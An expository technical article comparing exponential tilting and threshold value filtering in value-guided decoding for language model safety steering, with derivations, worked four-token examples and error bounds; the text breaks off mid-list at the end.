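# Thresholding versus exponential tilting in value-guided decoding: how errors in the value estimate change what a language model writes

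## How can a value estimate steer the choice of the next token?

Value-guided decoding controls a language model's output without retraining the model. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, a second model, usually much smaller, estimates how good the response is likely to be if a given token comes next. A decoding rule then uses these estimates to change the probabilities of the candidate tokens before one is chosen. Developers use value-guided decoding to make responses safer or more helpful, or to keep them to a topic or style.

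Two such rules are the exponential tilt and the value filter. The tilt multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of its value estimate. The filter removes tokens whose estimate is too low and leaves the rest in their original proportions. Estimates contain errors, which affect the two rules differently. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, argue that the tilt is more fragile because exponentiation can amplify even small errors. They concede that the filter is also vulnerable at tokens whose value is close to the cut-off. Which weakness matters more depends on how strong the tilt is and how many tokens have values near the cut-off.

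### Tokens, rewards and values

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler picks one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. This process repeats until the sampler picks a token that marks the end of the response. The unmodified model's next-token probabilities form the base policy, written π. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards, where a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability.

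The reward, r, is the score of a finished response. In safety work it is usually 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and the scorer can be a person, a program or another language model. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) sets the reward to zero at every step before the end-of-response token, and later work on safety steering follows the same convention. The central difficulty is therefore that the decoding rule has to choose each token before the response is complete and can be scored.

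An example from Einbinder and colleagues shows why looking at the token alone does not help. A user asks for tips for an aspiring jewel thief. The base model and the steered model give the same response up to "I can certainly provide some". The base model continues with "advice" and goes on to discuss planning a theft and not getting caught. The steered model continues with "tips" and ends up describing how to appraise jewellery. Neither word is harmful, but they differ in where the response tends to go next.

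The value captures this. Write V(a) for the value of adding candidate token a to the text so far:

V(a) = the expected reward if a comes next and the base policy finishes the response

With a 0/1 reward, V(a) is the probability of a safe ending. The average of V(a) over all candidates, weighted by the base policy π, equals the value of the text before the choice. Sampling from π therefore leaves the value unchanged on average, so a decoder must depart from π to raise it.

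### From FUDGE to the value filter

Scoring a partial text by its likely future goes back at least to Yang and Klein's *FUDGE* (2021). They trained a classifier to predict, from an unfinished text, whether the finished text would have some attribute, such as formality. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a token given that the finished text will have the attribute is proportional to the token's base probability times the probability of the attribute once the token is added. So they multiplied these two probabilities for each candidate token and rescaled the products to sum to one. They noted that multiplying the classifier's raw outputs by a constant could strengthen the control, but chose not to do so because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

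Mudgal and colleagues put the value in an exponent and gave it an adjustable strength. With V̂ for the learned estimate of V, their rule is

π_λ(a) = π(a) · exp(λV̂(a)) / Σ_b π(b) · exp(λV̂(b))

where the sum runs over all candidates b. This is the exponential tilt, also known as the Gibbs policy, after a distribution of the same form in statistical physics. The tilt strength λ sets how much the estimate counts. At λ = 0 the base policy is unchanged, and as λ grows the rule approaches always picking the token with the highest estimate. Many papers write 1/β for the same quantity. The rule is the exact solution of a trade-off between expected reward and distance from the base policy.

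Exponential tilting adds λ times the value estimate to the log of each token's base probability, then converts the results back to probabilities. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents this as the general form of token-level reward guidance, with methods differing mainly in the score they use.

In May 2026 Einbinder and colleagues proposed replacing the exponential with a hard threshold c:

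π_c(a) = π(a) / Z_c if V̂(a) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Here Z_c, the accepted mass, is the total base probability of the tokens that pass. Dividing by it makes the probabilities of those tokens add up to one. The rule works only if at least one token passes. How far a token's estimate exceeds the threshold makes no difference, so when c is 0.5, estimates of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same effect.

Scoring the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so implementations score only a shortlist. Yang and Klein scored the 200 tokens that the base model rated most likely. Einbinder and colleagues drew up to 40 candidates from the base policy and accepted the first one whose estimate reached c. If none of the 40 reached c, they took the candidate with the highest estimate, so at those steps the method is a greedy search on V̂ rather than a filter.

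### A four-token example

Suppose only four tokens, A to D, can come next. Their base probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their true values are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and the value estimates are exact. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter keeps A and B. The accepted mass is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so after filtering A has probability 0.4/0.7 = 0.571 and B has 0.3/0.7 = 0.429.

For the tilt at λ = 1, the products are 0.4 × e^0.9 = 0.984 for A, 0.604 for B, 0.298 for C and 0.111 for D. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.997, gives the probabilities in the table. The mean value is the chance of a safe ending if the rule chooses this one token and the base policy writes everything after it. The last two columns measure distance from the base policy.

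| Policy | A (V = 0.9) | B (V = 0.7) | C (V = 0.4) | D (V = 0.1) | Mean value | TV | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.660 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter, c = 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0 | 0 | 0.814 | 0.300 | 0.357 |
| Tilt, λ = 1 | 0.493 | 0.303 | 0.149 | 0.055 | 0.721 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| Tilt, λ = 10 | 0.905 | 0.092 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.880 | 0.505 | 0.617 |

Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no possible outcomes, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each outcome. Between the base policy and the filter, those differences are 0.171, 0.129, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6, so the TV is 0.3. This is the difference for the event "the next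 token is C or D", which has probability 0.3 under the base policy and 0 under the filter.

KL divergence, Σ q(a) · ln(q(a)/π(a)), measures how far a distribution q has moved from π. Its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. The filter multiplies both surviving probabilities by 1/0.7, so the logarithm is the same in every term and the total is ln(1/0.7) = 0.357 nats. KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping q and π in the formula makes it infinite here, because the base policy gives C and D some probability and the filter gives them none. KL divergence is therefore awkward for comparing a filter that uses exact values with one that uses mistaken values, since a single wrongly deleted token can make it infinite. The same error raises the TV only in line with the token's probability.

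The table also shows that the strength of exponential tilting depends heavily on λ. When values are probabilities, they all lie between 0 and 1, so the tilt at λ = 1 is mild and can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. The original FUDGE rule, which has no exponential, shifts the probabilities of these four tokens further, to 0.545, 0.318, 0.121 and 0.015. At λ = 10, the tilt increases the odds of A against D by a factor of e^8, nearly 3,000.

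The two rules also change the probability of B in opposite directions. B leads to a safe ending seven times in ten. The filter raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.429, while the strong tilt cuts it to 0.092 because A has a higher score. The tilt concentrates probability on the best-scored token, so it reaches a higher mean value, 0.880 against 0.814, but moves further from the base policy. Its advantage in this example depends on the estimates correctly identifying the best token.

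### Where the estimate comes from

The most direct way to find the value of a partial response is to have the base model finish it many times and count the safe endings. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes such a test of a probe, a small network that takes as input a language model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model already computes for each token. The team took 500 prompts, each with a response opening that annotators had marked as safe, recorded the probe's risk score at the end of each opening, and sampled eight continuations. About 2% of the continuations were unsafe for the openings with the lowest scores, compared with 43% for those with the highest. The hidden states at a harmless-looking opening therefore contain information about how the response will end.

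Sampling is too slow to use at every step, because drawing eight continuations for each of four candidates would mean generating 32 responses to choose one token. It is also imprecise. If a token's true value is 0.7, there is about a 6% chance that fewer than half of its eight samples will end safely, which would put its estimate below a threshold of 0.5.

A learned estimator spreads the computation over many texts. The developers sample complete responses from the base model, score each one, and attach that score to every prefix of the response. They train a model to predict the score from the prefix. Each label is a 0 or a 1 where the true value may be 0.7, but the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the labels, which is the value. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, training on these noisy labels leads to the same kind of solution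 as training on the true values would, as long as the responses come from the base model. They also describe a variant that uses the estimator's average prediction one token later as the target. This variant can learn from responses that another model produced, but its training targets include any errors the estimator already makes.

Einbinder and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the hidden states, using 5,000 prompts per dataset. They sampled 24 responses to each prompt for one dataset and 16 for the other two, and a language model judged their safety.

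*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) attributes errors in such an estimate to misspecification (no setting of the estimator's parameters reproduces the true value), imperfect optimisation and finite samples. Some training labels are also wrong. Einbinder and colleagues agreed with their judge on 256 of 280 responses in a balanced sample.

The training objective can also bias the value estimate. Because unsafe responses are rare, Einbinder and colleagues gave unsafe examples a weight of 0.7 and safe ones a weight of 0.3. Suppose a prefix has a true value of 0.7, so 70% of its examples are labelled safe and 30% unsafe. After weighting, the two groups count equally, and the best-fitting prediction is 0.5, ignoring a term in the objective that smooths predictions between neighbouring tokens. More data would not remove this gap of 0.2. Whether an error is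 a consistent underestimate like this one or random noise matters for both rules, since a threshold can be moved to compensate for a consistent shift more easily than for scattered mistakes.

### Steered text differs from the training text

Steering is itself another source of error in the value estimate. The estimator learns from text that the base policy tends to produce. When a decoding rule changes the choice of tokens, the response can drift into openings that were rare in the training data, so the estimator has had few examples of them.

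In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the distributional gap and treat it as the underlying cause of inaccurate value functions. They address it with iterative value refinement. They sample four responses per prompt from the base policy, score them and fit a value function. Then they steer the base policy with that function at a tilt strength of 2, sample new responses from the steered model, and fit the function again. Their main experiments use two rounds.

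The second round helped more on dialogue than on summarisation. Liu and colleagues tested it with a beam search, which generates several blocks of text at a time and keeps those with the highest estimated value. The average reward rose from 2.8 to 3.1 on multi-turn dialogue, but only from 4.25 to 4.3 on summarisation. A third round on dialogue added little. They also tested exponential tilting on summarisation at a range of strengths. The reward of the competing methods started to fall once the KL divergence per token passed 0.4. At a divergence of 0.8, the refined function still reached a reward of about 3.5, while the others stayed below 3.2. Estimates that get worse as text moves away from what the base model usually writes would produce this pattern.

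However, the experiments do not isolate that cause. Liu and colleagues measured the reward of the output, not the error of the value function. Their target value is also different. It is the expected reward when the best possible steered policy finishes the response, whereas V above assumes that the base policy does. Fitting a function to steered responses moves it towards their target and away from V, so part of the gain may come from the change of target rather than from better accuracy on unfamiliar text. Sampling noise also plays a part. In an earlier version of the work, *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) put much of the blame on sampling a single response per prompt, and in the 2026 experiments the reward rose with the number of responses even without a second round.

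A value estimator trained only on base-policy text can work well. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained one this way in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*. They report better results than PPO and DPO, two standard methods that retrain the model's weights, and results comparable to generating 128 complete responses and keeping the best.

Steering with a value estimate can also fail outright. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) fitted a value function for Llama3-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts with ten responses each. The average reward of the steered output fell as they strengthened the tilt, noticeably so even at small strengths. They conclude that the function did not provide a meaningful estimate of the reward. The early drop suggests a poor fit from the start more than drift away from the training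 text. This reading is tentative because their reward is not limited to the range from 0 to 1, so a strength that is small on their scale may already change the text a lot.

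## What problem does each rule solve exactly?

If the value estimates are exact (V̂ = V for every candidate token), each rule exactly solves an optimisation problem. In both problems, the solution is the next-token distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the base policy that meets a safety condition. The condition for the exponential tilt applies to the average value of the next token, while the condition for the value filter applies to every token separately.

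### A condition on the average value

Suppose a developer wants the chance of a safe ending, averaged over the possible next tokens, to be at least c. Of all the distributions q that meet this condition, the developer wants the one closest to the base policy:

minimise Σ q(a) · ln(q(a)/π(a)), subject to Σ q(a)V(a) ≥ c and Σ q(a) = 1

Einbinder and colleagues solve this with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method that turns each condition into a penalty term. The quantity to minimise becomes

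Σ q(a) · ln(q(a)/π(a)) + λ_t · (c − Σ q(a)V(a)) + α · (Σ q(a) − 1)

where λ_t and α are the multipliers. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each q(a) is zero:

ln(q(a)/π(a)) + 1 + α − λ_t V(a) = 0

Solving for q(a) gives π(a) · exp(λ_t V(a)) times a constant that is the same for every token. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one absorbs the constant and leaves the exponential tilt. The exponential comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence, so a different measure of distance would give a different rule.

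Each position t in the text has its own multiplier, λ_t. If the base policy's average value is already at least c, λ_t is zero and the tilt changes nothing. Otherwise, λ_t is the positive number that raises the average to exactly c. This number is unique because the average rises steadily with the strength of the tilt. If every candidate has a value below c, no tilt can raise the average to c.

Decoders that use the tilt usually apply one strength λ everywhere instead. Mudgal and colleagues derive this version by maximising λ times the gain in average value, minus the KL divergence. A fixed strength changes the text even where there is little danger. If two candidates have values of 0.99 and 0.90, the tilt at λ = 10 multiplies the odds of choosing the first over the second by e^0.9, about 2.5. Neither the filter nor the constrained tilt with c = 0.5 changes these odds. Einbinder and colleagues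 derive the constrained tilt, but their experiments test the fixed-strength rule, because they run their Controlled Decoding baseline with one λ per setting.

### A condition on every token

The filter comes from a stricter condition: q(a) must be zero for every token whose value is below c. Every distribution q that satisfies it also satisfies

KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖π_c) + ln(1/Z_c)

where π_c is the filtered policy and Z_c the accepted mass. The identity holds because, among the accepted tokens, π is simply Z_c times π_c. The second term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only when q equals π_c, so the filter is the unique solution. The condition treats all the accepted tokens alike, so there is no reason to change their relative probabilities.

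The KL divergence the filter adds at a step is therefore ln(1/Z_c), which depends only on how much probability passes. It is zero if every token passes, 0.69 nats if half the probability passes, and 4.6 nats if only 1% does.

The two conditions can lead to very different results at the same threshold. In the four-token example, the base policy's average value is 0.66:

| Rule | A (V = 0.9) | B (V = 0.7) | C (V = 0.4) | D (V = 0.1) | Average value | KL |
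|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained tilt, c = 0.5 (λ_t = 0) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.660 | 0 |
| Filter, c = 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0 | 0 | 0.814 | 0.357 |
| Constrained tilt, c = 0.8 (λ_t = 3.04) | 0.649 | 0.265 | 0.071 | 0.014 | 0.800 | 0.181 |
| Filter, c = 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.916 |

At c = 0.5 the constrained tilt changes nothing, because the average value is already 0.66. D keeps its base probability of 0.1 even though it ends badly nine times in ten, because A and B raise the average enough to offset it. The filter removes both C and D. At c = 0.8 both rules change the probabilities, but the filter allows only A and produces five times as much KL divergence as the tilt.

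At the same threshold c, the filtered policy is never closer to the base model than the constrained tilt. Every token the filter allows has a value of at least c, so the average value is also at least c and the filtered policy meets the tilt's condition. The constrained tilt is by definition the closest policy to the base model that meets that condition.

### From single steps to a safe response

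These conditions apply at each step, but the developer cares about the finished response. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if a policy keeps the average value at or above c at every step, its response is safe with probability at least c. At the last token the value is the reward, so the condition there requires the response to be safe with probability at least c. Averaging over all possible earlier tokens keeps that probability at or above c.

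The filter has the same proven minimum, c, but it does much better with exact values and a 0/1 reward. The value of a finished response is then 0 or 1, so any threshold above zero blocks the token that would complete an unsafe response. After the first token, at least one candidate always passes, because the text so far has a value of at least c and that value is the average of the next candidates' values. Every filtered response is therefore safe, whether c is 0.1 or 0.5, and the threshold only determines how early the filter intervenes. A learned estimate doesn't guarantee this, because it can be wrong about the last token too.

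### The smallest change for a given average

A tilt with a strength of about 3.61 reaches the same average value as the filter at c = 0.5. The tilt's probabilities are 0.685, 0.250, 0.056 and 0.010. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.228 nats, compared with 0.357 nats for the filter.

The tilt wins every such comparison. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Let p_λ be the tilted policy, and let q be any other policy with the same average value. Then

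KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖p_λ) + KL(p_λ‖π)

The log ratio ln(p_λ(a)/π(a)) equals λV(a) minus a constant, so its average depends only on the average value. Since q and p_λ have the same average value, they also give the same average log ratio, which under p_λ is KL(p_λ‖π). Adding KL(q‖p_λ) gives KL(q‖π), the divergence of q from the base policy. A KL divergence is never negative, so q cannot be closer to the base policy than the tilt is. In the example, the filter's 0.357 nats are the sum of 0.228 for the tilt and 0.129 for the filter's divergence from the tilt.

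The filter can still be the right choice, because the tilt with the same average picks C or D 6.6% of the time, and no finite strength would reduce that to zero. The extra 0.129 nats come from excluding them completely. The better rule depends on whether the developer wants a good average or wants to exclude low-value tokens altogether.

### The optimum over whole responses

The tilt's advantage holds for one token at a time. Mudgal and colleagues point out that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the one used to train language models on rewards, which applies to the whole response y:

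maximise the expected reward − (1/λ) · KL(q‖π), where q and π are now distributions over complete responses

The solution is again exponential, but the exponent contains the reward of the finished response instead of the value of a token:

π*(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(λr(y))

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets exponential tilting as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

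Nobody can compute π* directly, because that would mean summing over every possible response. But its next-token probabilities have a simple form. The probability that π* gives to token a is the total probability of all the responses that continue with a. It is therefore proportional to π(a) times a weight

w(a) = the average of exp(λr) over the base policy's completions after a

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, build a decoding method on this formula, and Rohatgi and colleagues start from the same weight in their analysis of imperfect estimates. With a 0/1 reward, a fraction V(a) of the completions is safe and contributes e^λ each. The rest contribute 1 each. So

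w(a) = V(a) · e^λ + (1 − V(a)) = 1 + (e^λ − 1) · V(a)

The exact weight is linear in V, while the exponential tilt uses exp(λV). The two are equal when V is 0 or 1. Between those values, the exponential weight is smaller than the exact one, and the gap becomes very large as λ grows.

For λ = 10 and two tokens with values of 0.9 and 0.5, the exponential weights are e^9 ≈ 8,103 and e^5 ≈ 148, so the tilt multiplies the odds in favour of the first token by e^4, about 55. The exact weights are about 19,824 and 11,014, which multiply the odds by only 1.8. An error in V also changes the exact weight by a smaller factor than the exponential weight, unless V is close to zero.

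The difference arises because V is calculated as if the base policy will write everything after the next token. The token-level tilt therefore weights each choice as if it were the last chance to improve the response, even though the decoder will steer the following tokens too. A token with a value of 0.5 still has many safe continuations, and later steering can select them. The exact weight accounts for this, so it penalizes the token less.

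The four-token example shows how the gap depends on the strength:

| Rule | A (V = 0.9) | B (V = 0.7) | C (V = 0.4) | D (V = 0.1) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt, λ = 1 | 0.493 | 0.303 | 0.149 | 0.055 | 0.721 |
| Exact weight, λ = 1 | 0.477 | 0.310 | 0.158 | 0.055 | 0.715 |
| Exponential tilt, λ = 10 | 0.905 | 0.092 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.880 |
| Exact weight, λ = 10 | 0.545 | 0.318 | 0.121 | 0.015 | 0.764 |

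The exponential is a good approximation at λ = 1, but at λ = 10 it is a different policy. The column of averages assumes that steering stops after this token, so the lower average in the last row does not mean a less safe response. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) gives the success rate of the whole-response optimum as p·e^λ / (p·e^λ + 1 − p), where p is the base model's own success rate. The optimum therefore multiplies the odds of a safe response by e^λ. If p is 0.66, the chance of a safe response rises to 0.84 at λ = 1 and to 0.99998 at λ = 10.

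The exponential form can be rescued by changing what goes into the exponent. Zhou and colleagues replace V with a regularised or "soft" value, which for a 0/1 reward is

Q(a) = (1/λ) · ln(1 + (e^λ − 1) · V(a))

Then exp(λQ) is the exact weight. At λ = 10, values of 0.9 and 0.5 become soft values of 0.989 and 0.931. The soft values are close because later steering can bring almost any response from either token to a safe end.

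Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, explains why tilting with the ordinary value in the exponent usually misses the whole-response optimum. Subtracting the value of the text so far from every candidate's value doesn't change the tilt at that step, because the subtracted number is the same for all candidates. Over a complete response, these differences add up to the reward minus a constant. The product of the token probabilities is therefore proportional to the optimum's π(y) · exp(λr(y)), divided by the product of the normalisers from all the steps. Zhang shows that this matches the optimum only if the product of those normalisers is the same for every response, which it usually is not. A normaliser tends to be larger where the candidates' values are more spread out, so the tilt gives too little probability to responses that pass through such points.

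### FUDGE and Controlled Decoding

As λ grows, the 1 in the exact weight becomes negligible and w(a) becomes proportional to V(a), which is the weight Yang and Klein use in FUDGE. Their rule is the strong-steering limit of the whole-response optimum. In the four-token example, the FUDGE probabilities match the exact ones to three decimal places at λ = 10.

FUDGE avoids the problem with normalisers. Its normaliser at each step is the average value of the candidates, which equals the value of the text so far. When we multiply the token probabilities, each step's normaliser cancels the previous step's weight. Only the final reward and the value at the start remain, so the probability of a response is π(y) · r(y)/V(start). This is the base model restricted to safe responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

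Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that of all the distributions that produce only safe responses, this restricted model is the closest to the base model. Many other distributions, including one that always gives the same safe answer, are equally safe and earn the same reward. Dymetman also proves that the whole-response tilt converges to the restricted model as λ grows, so for complete responses with a 0/1 reward, a hard filter and an infinitely strong tilt give the same distribution. The two rules differ at the level of tokens, where values lie between 0 and 1.

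Over the whole response, the restricted model's KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/p) nats, where p is the base model's chance of a safe ending. With p = 0.66 that is 0.416 nats, of which 0.099 come from the first token and an average of 0.317 from later tokens. The token-level tilt at λ = 10 diverges by 0.617 nats on the first token alone, more than the total needed to make every response safe. The value filter is not optimal over whole responses either. At c = 0.5 it diverges by 0.357 nats on the first token, and making every response safe after A or B adds at least 0.213 on average, for a total of at least 0.570.

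Controlled Decoding, the exponential tilt of Mudgal and colleagues, solves their token-level problem exactly but only approximates the whole-response optimum. Their reward is often a log-probability instead of a 0/1 score. In their dialogue experiments, it is the log of a classifier's probability that the response is helpful and harmless. At λ = 1, exp(V) is then the geometric mean of that probability over the possible completions, while FUDGE with the same classifier would use the ordinary mean. If half the completions after a token score 0.9 and half score 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3. Controlled Decoding therefore gives less weight than FUDGE to tokens with uncertain outcomes in this case as well. The paper's name "CD-FUDGE" can mislead because it refers to a value function trained in FUDGE's way but still used in an exponent.

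Zhou and colleagues show with a small example that the approximation can even favour the wrong token. One token always leads to a reward of 0.1, while the other leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 under the base policy and otherwise to 0. The tokens' values are therefore 0.1 and 0.05, so a very strong exponential tilt always picks the first and yields 0.1. The exact weight favours the second. At λ = 10 it multiplies the second token's odds against the first by about 400, and later steering leads to the full reward. This reversal requires a reward with more than two levels. With a 0/1 reward, both weights increase with V, so they rank the tokens in the same order and differ only in how strongly they separate them.

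Experiments on mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, are consistent with this. Zhou and colleagues used a value model with one billion parameters to steer Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The base model solved 69.1% of them. Controlled Decoding solved 77.8% with a KL divergence of 6.39, and Q♯, which uses the exact weight, solved 78.4% with a divergence of 2.65. On harder competition problems with Llama 3.1 8B, Controlled Decoding solved 45.3% with a divergence of 26.8, and Q♯ solved 46.7% with a divergence of 8.69. When they strengthened the steering, Controlled Decoding's divergence grew rapidly and its accuracy eventually fell below the base model's, while Q♯ remained more stable.

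The choice of weight is probably not the only cause, because Q♯ also trains its value model on steered text and with a loss suited to right-or-wrong outcomes. When Zhou and colleagues tested these two features separately on GSM8K, each added about one percentage point of accuracy, more than the 0.6 points that separate the two methods there. The gap in KL divergence is much larger and in the direction the formulas predict.

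## How far can a given error move the next-token probabilities?

Suppose every value estimate at one step is within η of the true value. Einbinder and colleagues derive how far such errors can move the next-token distribution under each rule. The limit for the exponential tilt depends only on the tilt strength and η, while the limit for the value filter depends on how much base probability lies close to the threshold.

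Both results use total variation distance (TV) to compare a rule's next-token probabilities under exact values with those under estimates. They assume the worst pattern of errors, in which an adversary chooses which estimates are too high and which are too low. Random errors usually change the probabilities less. TV also doesn't reflect how dangerous a change is. Moving probability from a safe token to a slightly less safe one counts as much as moving the same amount to a very unsafe one.

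### The limit for the tilt

The error on token a, d(a) = V̂(a) − V(a), multiplies the token's weight by exp(λd(a)), so the odds of token a against token b are multiplied by exp(λ(d(a) − d(b))). The two errors differ by at most 2η, which happens when one estimate is η too high and the other η too low. The odds can therefore change by a factor of up to e^(2λη). For η = 0.15, this factor is 1.35 at λ = 1 and about 20 at λ = 10.

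The limit on the odds also limits the TV, which is the largest change in probability that the errors cause for any set of tokens. If a set has probability x under the exact tilt, the errors can multiply its odds, x/(1 − x), by at most e^(2λη).

A large change in odds can be a small change in probability. Multiplying the odds by 20 raises a probability of 0.001 to 0.02, and one of 0.99 to 0.9995. Setting the derivative of the increase to zero shows that it is largest when the odds start at e^(−λη) and end at e^(λη), equally far on either side of even odds. The probability then rises by

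e^(λη)/(1 + e^(λη)) − 1/(1 + e^(λη)) = (e^(λη) − 1)/(e^(λη) + 1) = tanh(λη/2)

The total variation distance is at most tanh(λη/2), whatever the values are. This bound is close to λη/2 when λη is small and levels off at 1 when λη is large.

Einbinder and colleagues prove the same bound with a convexity argument. They also show that it is sharp: errors can reach it if some set of tokens has a probability of exactly 1/(1 + e^(λη)) under the exact tilt. The worst errors raise every estimate in that set by η and lower all the others by η. In a small vocabulary there may be no such set. The exact worst case is then the largest value, over all sets, of

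(K − 1) · x(1 − x) / (1 + (K − 1) · x), where K = e^(2λη)

When λη is small, the bound is close to λη/2, so errors in the estimates can cause a TV larger than η only if λ is above about 2. At λ = 1, an error of 0.1 on every token moves the distribution by at most 0.05. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves a related result for the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. No single probability changes by more than half the largest change in any score. The tilt's scores change by at most λη, so each probability changes by at most λη/2.

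### The limit for the filter

An error affects the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold c. A token that should pass can fail if its value is at least c but below c + η, and these tokens have total base probability M₊. A token that should fail can pass if its value is at least c − η but below c, and these tokens have total base probability M₋.

Suppose the errors remove tokens with total base probability r and add tokens with total base probability s. The accepted mass changes from Z_c to Z_c − r + s. The TV equals one minus the overlap of the two distributions, where the overlap adds up the smaller of the two probabilities for each token. Only the tokens that pass both times contribute to it. Their base probability is Z_c − r, and the smaller probability comes from dividing by the larger accepted mass. So

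TV = 1 − (Z_c − r) / max{Z_c, Z_c − r + s} = max{r/Z_c, s/(Z_c − r + s)}

Neither term decreases when r or s grows. The worst case therefore removes and adds as much as possible, with r = M₊ and s = M₋:

largest TV = max{M₊/Z_c, M₋/(Z_c − M₊ + M₋)}

This matches the result of Einbinder and colleagues. In one special case, where the errors remove every token that should pass and add none, no token passes the filter and a fallback rule has to pick one.

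If no value is within η of the threshold, M₊ and M₋ are both zero and the filter keeps exactly the right tokens. No finite tilt strength above zero gives the same guarantee. But the tilt's bound shrinks steadily as η shrinks, while the filter's worst case can be close to 1 even when η is very small.

### Comparing the two limits

In the four-token example, take η = 0.15. C has a value of 0.4, so an overestimate can push it over the threshold of 0.5. B, at 0.7, is too far above the threshold for an underestimate to remove it. So M₊ = 0 and M₋ = 0.2, and the filter's worst case is 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.222.

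The table shows how the limits change with η. The filter column gives exact worst cases and the tilt columns give the tanh bound.

| Largest error η | Filter, c = 0.5 | Tilt, λ = 1 | Tilt, λ = 3 | Tilt, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.245 |
| 0.15 | 0.222 | 0.075 | 0.221 | 0.635 |
| 0.30 | 0.429 | 0.149 | 0.422 | 0.905 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.221 | 0.588 | 0.978 |

At η = 0.15, the tilt's worst case exceeds the filter's once λ is above about 3. If T is the filter's worst case, the tilt's bound equals T at λ = ln((1 + T)/(1 − T))/η, which is 3.01 here. The tilt's exact worst case is close to the bound at λ = 1 and λ = 3, but at λ = 10 it is about 0.58, compared with a bound of 0.635. This worst case occurs when the errors lower A's estimate to 0.75, raise B's to 0.85, and also raise C's and D's. A's probability then falls from 0.905 to 0.322, and B's rises from 0.092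 to 0.656.

The figure for λ = 1 is low partly because the tilt does little at that strength. With exact values, the tilt moves the distribution only 0.095 from the base policy, so a shift of 0.075 caused by error is nearly as large as the steering itself. A fairer comparison sets λ = 3.61, where the tilt reaches the same average value as the filter. The tilt's worst case is then 0.261, slightly above the filter's 0.222.

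But an error can move the probabilities more under the filter than under the tilt if a likely token's value is near the threshold. If B's value is 0.52 instead of 0.7 and η is reduced to 0.03, B's estimate is between 0.49 and 0.55, so the filter might remove it. Removing B would take away 0.3 of the accepted mass of 0.7, which gives a TV of 0.429. For the tilt at λ = 10, the TV is at most 0.149.

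Even that bound is larger than the tilt's exact worst case. At λ = 10 the tilt already gives A 98% of the probability, and the worst-case TV is 0.016. At other strengths it is never more than about 0.04. A very strong tilt nearly always picks the top-scored token, and errors can change which token that is only if the best two tokens have values less than 2η apart. Here A leads B by 0.38, and errors of 0.03 can close a gap of at most 0.06. In the original example A leads by only 0.2, so errors of 0.15 can reverse the order, and the worst-case TV approaches 1 as λ grows.

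A small value error can therefore change the probabilities substantially under a strong tilt when the best tokens are nearly tied, and under a filter when likely tokens are close to the threshold. For example, if two very safe tokens are nearly tied, a small error can make a strong tilt switch from one to the other, but it doesn't affect a filter with a threshold of 0.5.

Einbinder and colleagues plot the worst cases for the filter and the tilt when values are far from the threshold, spread evenly between 0 and 1, or concentrated near the threshold. As values move away from the threshold, the filter does better than the tilt, especially at large λ. If the base probability is spread evenly over values from 0 to 1 and c is 0.5, M₊ and M₋ are both η and the accepted mass is 0.5. The filter's worst case is then 2η and the tilt's is about λη/2 for small errors, so the two are equal at λ = 4.

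If half as much probability lay near the threshold and the accepted mass stayed the same, they would be equal at λ = 2. Einbinder and colleagues tested the tilt at strengths from 0.2 to 10, which include values on both sides of these crossover points.

### Gradual changes and jumps

In the example where B has a value of 0.52, suppose B's estimate falls gradually to 0.49 while the other estimates stay fixed. The filter keeps B's probability at 0.429 until the estimate falls below 0.5, then reduces it to zero. The tilt at λ = 10 lowers B's probability smoothly from 0.016 to 0.012.

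Some jump is unavoidable for a rule that excludes tokens, at least when KL divergence is the measure. Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Approximation*, study rules that choose among options according to their scores. They prove that no rule can do both of the following:

- never pick an option whose score is more than a fixed margin below the best;
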